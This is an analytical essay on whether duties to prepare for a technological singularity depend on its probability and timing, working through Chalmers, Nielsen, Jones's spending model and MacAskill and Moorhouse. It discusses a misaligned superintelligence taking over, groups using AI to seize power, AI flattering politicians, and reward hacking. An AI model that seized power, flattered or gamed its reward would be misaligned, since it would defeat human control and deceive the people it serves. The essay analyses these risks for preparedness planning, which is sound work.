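# Whether duties to prepare for a possible technological singularity depend on probability and timing

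## What a duty to prepare is, and where probability and timing enter

A technological singularity is a possible transition in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes very fast. Some people think humanity, or particular governments, companies and researchers, ought to prepare for it. They disagree about how much this duty depends on the transition's probability and timing. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred, or who expects the transition in the next century, may conclude there is nothing to do yet, while others think neither belief makes much difference.

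### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

Writers most often propose that a singularity would come about through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

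The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into wide use in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He meant the point at which minds greater than human drive progress and people's models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Other writers have used "singularity" for any technological change too fast to predict, or for a literal point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reserved it for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. People can use the word without believing that the event will happen. Many current forecasts concern a less extreme event, such as the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate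 of technological progress. Forecast dates depend heavily on the event being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Preparation, haste and prohibition

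Preparation is anything people do beforehand to make the transition go better, such as research, institutions, laws, training, reserves and agreements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists many candidates. Democratic countries could spread data centres and chip production among themselves so that no small group controls the most advanced AI. Governments could change their procurement rules so that civil servants doing sensitive work can use the best models. Lawyers could start drafting rules for digital minds and for property in space.

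Preparing for the transition is different from hastening or halting it. Good's essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is a reason to hasten the transition. Vinge thought a ban was hopeless because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He still believed that people could set the initial conditions and so make a better outcome more likely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly separates the question of whether society should develop transformative AI at all from the question of how much it should spend to reduce the danger if nobody can stop the development. A duty to prepare mainly concerns the second question.

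In practice, preparing for a singularity can also affect its timing. A law that requires safety tests before release is a preparation, but it also slows development. MacAskill and Moorhouse even consider starting the intelligence explosion sooner, because they think it would then be spread over more years and its fastest phase would be easier to manage. Delay alone does not prepare anyone. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time has value only if safety research done in that time improves protection.

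### What "duty" can mean

The claim that humanity ought to prepare may mean only that, on the evidence, the world would go better if people did. The strength of this kind of duty depends on every estimate behind it, including the probability of the transition.

A duty can also be owed by one party to another, who has grounds for complaint if it goes unmet. For duties of this kind, the relation between the parties matters as well as the size of the benefit. A company that trains a system capable of harming bystanders owes them care, while a charity that could reduce the same danger by the same amount may have excellent reasons to do so without owing the bystanders anything.

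Other duties come with a role, and Sarma and colleagues sort the work by role. They ask governments to build the expertise to evaluate AI systems and to set up forums for international coordination, and research funders to pay for better forecasting and measurement. AI companies should do safety research and track how far AI is automating their own research, which outsiders could track only from indirect signs and much less reliably. Humanity as a whole has no office or budget, so a duty that falls on it achieves little until somebody decides who is responsible for each part.

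### Three probabilities

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, given their evidence. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date of the transition. In 2010, for example, Chalmers's credence in human-level AI before 2100 was somewhere over one half, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

Arguments about preparation often run together three different probabilities:

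- the probability that the transition happens within some period;
- the probability that it goes badly if nobody prepares;
- the probability that a given preparation changes the result.

Someone can be highly confident about one of these and hold almost any view of the others. A forecaster may be sure that the transition is coming and expect it to go well without help. A pessimist may expect disaster and think that no available measure would prevent it, in which case the size of the danger is no reason to spend money on those measures. "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, combines the chance of the transition with the chance that it goes badly, but it doesn't indicate whether anything would help. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts in general: a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little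 about whether a particular action would change that chance.

Evidence about what would help is also the scarcest. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard from AI. In Gan's model of an AI company, whether the company can meet its limits on both risk and time depends on this number. The model's scale comes from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The final system is about 57 times too dangerous to meet a monthly limit on risk, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, and research is as productive as the model's fitted value, this takes at least 17 months. The company has at most 30 months for all development before a rival could overtake it. If research were half as productive, with the same forecast of the danger, the halvings alone would take more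 than 34 months, and no plan could meet both limits.

### The basic test

The simplest way to combine these quantities uses expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Four symbols are enough:

- *p* is the chance that the transition happens in the period under consideration.
- *q* is the amount by which the preparation lowers the chance of a bad outcome, if the transition happens.
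- *L* is the size of the loss in a bad outcome.
- *C* is the cost of the preparation, in the same units as *L*.

Suppose that a transition without preparation goes badly with probability *r*. Doing nothing then carries an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. Preparing brings the probability down to *r* − *q*, so the expected loss becomes *p* × (*r* − *q*) × *L*, plus the cost *C*, which has to be paid whether or not the transition comes. Preparing is better when

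*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a government is considering a $5 billion programme. Its advisers put the chance of a transition in the next twenty years at 10%. They think a transition would have a 20% chance of going badly without the programme and a 19% chance with it, so *q* is 0.01. A bad outcome would cost $10 trillion. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice the programme's cost. The programme would still break even if the chance of a transition were only 5%. But if it lowered the chance of a transition going badly by only 0.4 percentage points, the expected benefit would be $4 billion, less than the programme's cost, even though the chance of a transition was still 10%.

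Each symbol is open to dispute. The cost should be net of any good the programme would do without a singularity, which may leave no cost for some programmes. The value of *q* can be negative because bad preparation does harm. Sarma and colleagues, for example, warn that premature regulation can favour large incumbents and hamper defensive uses of AI. The value of *L* depends on who counts, and is much larger if it includes people who would have been born had humanity not gone extinct.

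The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out a close relative of this test for a society that can spend any share *s* of its income on safety. The best share satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, which combines the chance of the transition with the chance that it goes badly. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of present consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so *V* is around 180. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, and the best share is close to that. Jones offers the effectiveness of 0.01 as a plausible lower bound,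 without supporting data, and the best share is very sensitive to this value. In the full model it is 15.8% of national income at the baseline values, but it drops to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective, even though the risk stays at 1%.

### Why timing needs a second comparison

Timing already affects the basic test, since *p* covers a particular period. But a programme that passes the test today might do better if it started in five years. Preparing now therefore has to be better than both doing nothing and preparing later, when people will know more but will have lost some of their choices. The value of the option to wait is what people gain by learning more before they choose, minus what they lose by delaying.

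The government in the example can make this comparison too. Starting now is worth $10 billion minus $5 billion, or $5 billion. Suppose that in five years everyone will know whether the transition is coming. A government that waits will then spend the $5 billion only if it is, which has a probability of 10%. A late start may achieve less, so let *k* be the share of the programme's effect that survives the delay. If the transition does come, the programme is worth $100 billion × *k* minus its cost, and the expected value of waiting is a tenth of that. If the delay does no damage (*k* = 1), waiting is worth $9.5 billion and easily wins. If only 40% of the effect survives, waiting is worth $3.5 billion and the government should start now. The two plans are equal at 55%. In general, starting now is better when

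*p* × (1 − *k*) × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

The left side is the protection that would be lost by delaying, and the right side is the money that waiting would save if no transition comes. A programme can therefore pass the basic test by a wide margin and still be premature. This happens more often when the transition is less probable.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that five years will resolve the uncertainty. If people will know no more by then, they have no reason to wait for better information. The case for waiting also depends on lead time, which is how long a preparation takes to work once started. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that rivals may agree to share power only while neither knows who will come out ahead. *k* could be close to zero for such work. It is higher for manual searches for new drugs, which they think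 people can largely leave until AI speeds up the work.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in climate policy. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. With realistic climate figures, the irreversible damage from waiting usually outweighs the value of learning more first. Gan finds a similar tension in AI safety, where later research may be more productive but leaves earlier systems unprotected.

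There are also choices between a full commitment and none. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, a company can run a cheap pilot to learn more before making the large decision. The public counterpart might be a small team that evaluates AI systems before a government commits to a large programme. Restraint in building the technology can serve a similar purpose. In the model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), going slowly now preserves the chance to halt later if the technology proves too dangerous. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, however, waiting counts as an option only if the party that waits can still act later and faces a limited loss in the meantime. A sudden and irreversible singularity could violate both conditions.

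### Five positions and what divides them

Some people hold that even a small chance of a singularity requires preparation, a thought Chalmers expressed in passing. Others argue that work should start early however distant the date, because some of it takes a long time and some opportunities close. A third group would leave most preparation until people know more about the systems they are preparing for. The legal scholar Edward Rubin, in *Beneficial Precaution*, favours measures such as job retraining, which bring immediate benefits or do little harm even if no singularity comes. Still others hold that some duties do not depend on expected value, because they rest on what people owe one another or on the offices they hold.

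These positions differ on three questions. The first is how much the duty varies with probability, especially when *p* is tiny and *L* is enormous. The second is whether those who wait will get a warning in time, and whether early work on distant problems has been worthwhile. The third is how to divide preparation between early and late dates when a reasonable timeline includes both.

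## The view that even a small chance is enough

In his 2010 article, Chalmers argued that superintelligent machines will arrive within centuries unless something stops them. His practical conclusion depends on a much weaker claim. If there is even a small chance of a singularity, he wrote, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can influence the result. A critic who doubts every step of his argument can still accept this conclusion. To reject it, the critic has to show that the chance is negligible or that thinking about it would be useless.

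### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
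2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. This is deliberately generous. Many earlier predictions used a time scale of decades, but some of them extrapolated trends in computer hardware, and Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main obstacle was software.

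Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it, and that a good enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that the evolution of intelligence may have been extraordinarily lucky. Only creatures that had this luck exist to ask about it, so their existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

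The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Improving a simulation of a human brain, for example, would not keep making it smarter. But people usually find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm, and a modest improvement on human-level AI is enough for AI+.

The third premise is Good's idea that better designers design still better designers. It requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers thinks larger gains are more plausible, since small differences in ability between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design, but he admits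 that he has no conclusive argument. A teacher in one of his audiences pointed out that the same reasoning seems to imply a "teaching explosion", in which superb teachers train even better teachers without end. Nobody expects this, presumably because the proportionality thesis fails for teaching. Chalmers wrote that his whole case may depend on whether the thesis holds for AI, and regretted that none of his commentators had examined it closely.

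A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Wars, accidents and resource shortages are possible defeaters. Motives can also be defeaters, through loss of interest or deliberate prevention, and Chalmers thought they were the most likely obstacle. He was unsure that prevention could last. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not block AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

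### From thinking to spending

In two of the 26 commentaries that Chalmers answered, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that people should worry about other things, such as environmental catastrophe, nuclear war or dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. If there is a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

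A small chance of a singularity may justify a small research effort without justifying a large programme. Suppose that a hundred researchers cost $200,000 each per year and work for ten years, for a total of $200 million. If the chance of a singularity is 1% and a bad outcome would cost $10 trillion, their work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a singularity going badly by 0.2 percentage points. A $5 billion programme would have to lower that chance by five percentage points.

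Chalmers also argues that nobody can reasonably judge whether researchers' thinking will improve the outcome without first doing a good deal of thinking. This is a strong reason to begin an inquiry, but it weakens as the inquiry goes on, because the early results should start to indicate whether more work would help. The argument also does not establish who in particular must do the thinking.

### How low a reasonable credence can go

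Some people would refuse even the hundred researchers because they regard the singularity as nonsense. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work out how low a credence such a person could defend. He divided Vinge's scenario into three events:

- *A*: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
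- *B*: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far exceed humans.
- *C*: the world changes enormously as a result, which is the singularity.

*C* requires *B*, and *B* requires *A*, so the probability of the singularity is

*p*(*C*) = *p*(*A*) × *p*(*B* given *A*) × *p*(*C* given *B*).

Nielsen thought that a reasonable person could put each of the first two factors anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and the third between 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying the three factors then gives a probability between 0.2% and about 73%. He considered both ends extreme. With narrower limits of 0.2 to 0.8 for the first two factors and 0.3 to 0.8 for the third, the range is about 1% to about 50%.

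The argument against extreme estimates is that people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Nielsen argued that putting the chance of human-level AI within a century at 1% would require a deep understanding of how human thought works and how it differs from computation, which nobody had. An estimate of 99% would be just as rash, because an unknown bottleneck or a collapse of civilisation could prevent human-level AI. Someone who calls the singularity nonsense therefore has to identify the step that will almost certainly fail and explain how they know, rather than just find the idea outlandish.

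Readers of Nielsen's post raised two good objections. One was that the method would give a respectable probability to anything people know little about, such as teacups in space. Nielsen replied that people often know more than they think. For example, a teapot orbiting Saturn could only have got there on one of very few spacecraft, and the builders closely controlled the spacecraft's weight, so the probability of such a teapot is tiny.

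The other objection is harder to answer. An anonymous reader noted that the lower limit depends on the number of steps. If the last step is split into two, each with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, the lowest possible result falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, though nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen answered that splitting a step leaves its overall probability the same. That is true, but the reader objected to assigning every step a similar range, and a fair split would have to give the smaller steps higher probabilities. The method also considers only one route. Another reader suggested that human-level software could transform the world without any *B*, because people could copy it and run it fast, and Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable. The figure of one in 500 is therefore a rough judgment about how sure anyone can be, but the demand that dismissive critics name the step that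 fails does not depend on it.

### What a 1% risk is worth

Jones's cost-benefit model extends the argument from thinking to spending. The official American value of a life is $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than annual output per person, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts at around $86,000, but the $100,000 protects all of a person's remaining years. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spreading the sum over that period comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

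Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly because people cut back their economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The comparison shows that a rich country will make large sacrifices to save lives, but Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

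In the full model, a society divides its income between consumption and safety for ten years, then faces a single risk of extinction. This risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering the total to 0.75%.

Someone aged 40 has about 40 years left to live. When the danger arrives ten years later, 30 of those years remain, with a value of $7.5 million. After a small discount for delay, this is about 120 times a person's annual consumption. Since spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, removing all of that half is worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. Call this quantity *W*. Let *ξ* be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* the number of years in the period. Jones's rule is to spend nothing if

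*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

The left side is roughly the dollar value of the protection that the first dollar buys. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so the first dollar is worth spending. Later dollars buy less protection, which is why the best budget stops at 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones summarises the conditions for spending nothing as "Little risk, or not much can be done". These conditions hold when the product falls below one, which happens if the initial risk is under about a third of 1% or if spending is much less effective.

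In 10 million simulations, Jones drew the initial risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varied the other assumptions as well. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Budgets between these are rarely best in this model because spending rises steeply once the threshold is passed. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not an independent estimate of how likely it is that spending would be wasted. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the best budget was zero fell to 12.8%.

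The best annual share also depends on the date. If the danger is 20 years away and its probability is still 1%, the best share is 10.2%, because there are more years in which to spend.

### A problem with the baseline

The baseline budget exceeds Jones's own estimate of what safety is worth. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's income, but spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income and removes only two-thirds of that risk. This happens because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

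With all ten years counted, the first dollar at the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of protection, so the best budget is zero. Each result in the model then corresponds to a risk ten times as high. The table compares the two ways of counting. Jones gives the middle-column results for 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the rest come from solving the same equation.

| Extinction risk if nobody spends | Best annual share of GDP, as Jones counts the cost | Best annual share, with all ten years counted |
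|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

Both columns have a threshold, just under 0.25% in the middle column and about 2.4% in the last. Above the threshold, spending rises much faster than the risk at first, and then more slowly. Doubling the risk from 0.25% to 0.5% multiplies Jones's best budget by more than ten, while doubling it from 1% to 2% raises the budget by less than half.

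The correction weakens the claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify very large spending. Jones told Gilson that at 1% "we're willing to take actions that are economically large and meaningful", and that spending should be at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. At the effectiveness the model assumes, a 1% risk doesn't justify this, and the best level of spending would also be zero in most of the simulations with risks of up to 2%. But the median risks in the survey of AI researchers would still justify enormous budgets.

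Nielsen's moderate credences fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the chance of a singularity is spread evenly over the century, and a singularity has a 20% chance of causing extinction. A 50% credence then implies an extinction risk of 1% per decade, which is Jones's baseline. A 1% credence implies a risk of 0.02% per decade, for which the best budget is zero under either way of counting. People with these two credences can agree with Chalmers that somebody should think about the matter and still disagree about whether a government should pay for anything more.

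### Present lives and future growth

Jones's main results count only the remaining years of people already alive, so they don't depend on the longtermist argument that a tiny reduction in risk is worth a great deal because so many people may live in the future. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, with lives worth twice as much as the remaining life of an average American, the best budget at a 1% risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. With all ten years of cost counted, it rises from zero to about 5%. At a risk this low, whether large spending is worthwhile could depend on concern for the next generation.

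In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones had earlier studied whether to accept AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. According to Jones's later summary, people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption would accept a 33% chance of extinction. More risk-averse people would accept 2% or less, or about 25% if AI also halved death rates. A society that accepts this gamble still has reason to reduce the risk if it can do so cheaply.

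### If the effectiveness is a guess

The most damaging objection to the model is that Jones has no data to support the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. No country has spent anything close to that amount. The best budget depends on this assumption. As Jones counts the cost, the best budget is 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, and 15.8% if it removes half. The best budget falls to 12.5% if spending a year's GDP removes 80%, because a problem that is easier to solve needs less money.

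For a modest budget, one can avoid the guess by calculating how effective the spending would have to be. Jones thinks $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify. At $10 million per life and 340 million Americans, spending this sum once is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. Even this small reduction is larger than the model's baseline assumption implies, and the money would have to be between two and three times as effective as Jones assumes to achieve it.

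The model's estimate of what the first dollar achieves is based on the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. The first projects could be far better value than the average, especially when few people have worked on a problem. This part of the model also determines whether there is a threshold probability below which no spending is justified. In Jones's shorter formula, if a 1% increase in spending always reduces the risk by the same percentage, the best budget shrinks with the risk but never reaches zero. Even a very small chance would then justify some spending, though perhaps only enough for Chalmers's hundred researchers.

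Uncertainty about how well a measure will work is therefore a poor reason to do nothing. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which estimate is right, so a measure with a one-in-ten chance of working very well may be worth funding even if it will probably achieve nothing. But the average benefit has to account for harmful projects, such as research that makes dangerous systems easier to build, and this favours small trials over immediately committing several percent of GDP.

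### Whether people would pay

The economist Judith Chevalier raises a different difficulty in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's paper. She accepts that society should invest significantly against the danger. But agencies developed the $10 million figure for hazards such as car and plane accidents, and it may not reflect what people will pay to prevent extinction. As a test, she estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on an asteroid defence programme that reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population over ten years by about 12 in a million. For 340 million people, this implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

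People may care about preventing extinction even if their government spends little on it. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults said that NASA should not take on asteroid defence. The public may be bad at judging whether a government spends enough on rare disasters. This is harder to judge for AI, because the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion and it is much less clear how to reduce it than how to deflect an asteroid.

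*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) offers another explanation for low spending. In its models, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to be around to enjoy what they save. This weakens their incentive to invest in avoiding extinction. In Jones's model, by contrast, a higher risk strengthens that incentive if money can reduce the risk. Other dangers that the money cannot reduce would lower the best budget in Jones's model too, because people would be less likely to live to see the years it protects.

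Jones also leaves open who would pay. Chevalier points out that a country whose people stay home during a pandemic or that buys vaccines mostly protects its own citizens, whereas a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay. Some might even speed up their own AI development while a rival holds back, which could cancel the protection the rival had paid for.

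## The view that preparation should start early, however distant the date

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the right time to start preparing depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He was responding to a view held by many people who accept that a singularity could be dangerous, which is that it is too far off to worry about. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take.

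### Lead time

Uncertainty about how long preparation will take is itself a reason to start early. Suppose a danger is exactly 50 years away and preparation could take anything from 10 to 60 years, with every length equally likely. People who start now have a one in five chance of finishing too late. If they wait 20 years, the chance rises to three in five.

The case for preparing early is easy to make for an asteroid, because astronomers would know its date and path, and engineers would know what they had to deflect. Nobody knows the date or design of a superintelligent system, so early work may address the wrong design. Russell prefers the analogy of a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe when they arrive. This is a good answer to the charge that the danger is as far-fetched as overpopulation on Mars, because companies and governments already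 put huge resources into making AI more capable. But it doesn't show which preparations take a long time.

### Leaving the work to a superintelligence

The main objection to starting early is that a superintelligence could solve most of the problems people would be preparing for. MacAskill and Moorhouse state it as a dilemma. If a superintelligence is misaligned, with goals that conflict with human interests, it will take over and all other preparation will be wasted. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. Either way, the only useful preparation is work on alignment.

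They accept this conclusion for some kinds of work, such as searching for drugs by hand. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, since both will probably come late. They still want a few people to develop expertise in these technologies, because they could affect other problems.

*Which questions can’t we punt?*, a memo on priorities in AI strategy research, proposes postponing questions about space governance, the welfare of AI systems and even the alignment of superintelligence unless someone has a specific reason to work on them now. It guesses that the world's capacity for this kind of research will be 100 times greater in about five years, though this could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years.

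But early work can be worthwhile even if AI will probably make it redundant. A commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?* imagined a 50% chance that AI will do over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing in time. Work done today then keeps about half its value. If the chance of help is 90%, today's work keeps about a tenth. If a researcher's best project on a late problem would be worth three times as much as any project on an early one without AI's help, the researcher should still choose the late problem when the chance of help is 50%, but not when it is 90%.

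The commenter doubted that anyone could often be more than 90% sure of such help, because AI may improve at engineering before it improves at philosophy, outsiders may lack access to the best systems, and new ideas need time to spread before a decision. One of the memo's authors disagreed, suggesting that people living before the industrial revolution could safely have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space before anyone went to the Moon.

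There may also be no aligned superintelligence to ask. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has established.

### Problems and deadlines that come first

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the objection when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. They expect this danger to come before the danger of an AI seizing power for itself, since a takeover is easier when the AI is helping people who already have some power. AI may also damage public debate before it is good enough to help govern the systems causing the damage.

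Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead. States could agree to a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would give them time to consult a superintelligence about how to govern space.

The timing of other opportunities does not depend on when a singularity might occur. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty, has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so new rules on asteroid mining could still be in force during an intelligence explosion. The treaty's long life is only moderate evidence for this, though, because few states have yet had much to gain by breaking it, and such rules may fail once the resources become valuable.

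Some preparations, such as treaties, take years for reasons that more intelligence would not remove. One reason is that institutions have fixed schedules. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the announcement of the trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. People also need time to learn. If humans are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know and believe, and they may not be able to learn fast enough once an intelligence explosion is under way. Political terms usually last years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer, so the people in power during a fast transition will mostly be those whom voters and company boards chose before it began.

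Early work can also affect the help that AI gives later. Developers can decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or help with a scheme that serves only the politician's interests, and later systems may inherit these standards. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests that creating training data, tests and software could make AI useful for research on long-term strategy three to six months sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, three to six months would bring as much progress as two and a half to five years do now.

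### Sharing power before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that rivals who do not yet know which of them will win are behind a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. In their example, the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they are the first to build superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of everything, even though the average share is the same.

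Extra power and resources are usually worth less to those who already have a lot. Suppose a country values a share of the total at the square root of that share. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45. A 20% chance of everything, with nothing otherwise, is worth only 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. Since √0.04 is also 0.2, the country should accept any guarantee above 4% instead of the gamble.

Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, should by the same reasoning accept any guarantee above 64%. Together they need 68% to be satisfied, so 32% is left to bargain over. If the leader's chance of winning is *w*, the amount left over is

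1 − *w*² − (1 − *w*)² = 2*w*(1 − *w*).

This is half of everything when the race is even, about 2% when the leader is 99% sure of winning, and zero once the winner is known. An agreement that would benefit both sides today might no longer benefit the leader later.

The square root represents fairly mild risk aversion, 0.5 on the standard scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most people score above 1 and that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. At 1.4, if the loser still keeps 1% of everything, a 20% chance of winning is worth no more than a guaranteed 1.6% share.

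An agreement could still fail if both countries think they have an 80% chance of winning, because each will then demand at least 64% and no division can satisfy both. It could also fail because nobody would be able to force the winner to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, though they think AI could help.

Proponents of early preparation apply the same reasoning within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But once it is clear who stands to gain that control, they will resist restrictions.

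### Research before the systems exist

The objection makes an exception for alignment, but critics have also doubted that anyone can usefully study alignment decades in advance. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can, in five steps that *SSC Discussion*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reproduces:

1. If humanity doesn't destroy itself, it will eventually create human-level AI.
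2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Such AI will eventually overpower humanity so completely that human survival depends on its goals.
4. Research that people can do now will improve the chances of getting those goals right.
5. People should probably start now, because it is unwise to wait for a clear and present need.

Alexander was more than 95% confident of each of the three claims about the future, but only about 50% confident of the two about present research. The claims about the future include no dates, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2300 can accept them all. The case for starting now therefore depends on whether research today would help.

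Commenters had suggested that early research would not help. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, they joked, he might have told people to lock up their punch cards where German spies couldn't read them. Alexander replied that some problems affect broad classes of minds, whatever their design. For example, people with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times to stimulate those areas and lose interest in everything else. Any system that learns from rewards might likewise find a way to increase its reward signal without doing its task. Someone could also manipulate a system that maximises expected value by promising it a large enough reward, even if the promise was not believable. Researchers can study these problems without knowing how a future system will be coded.

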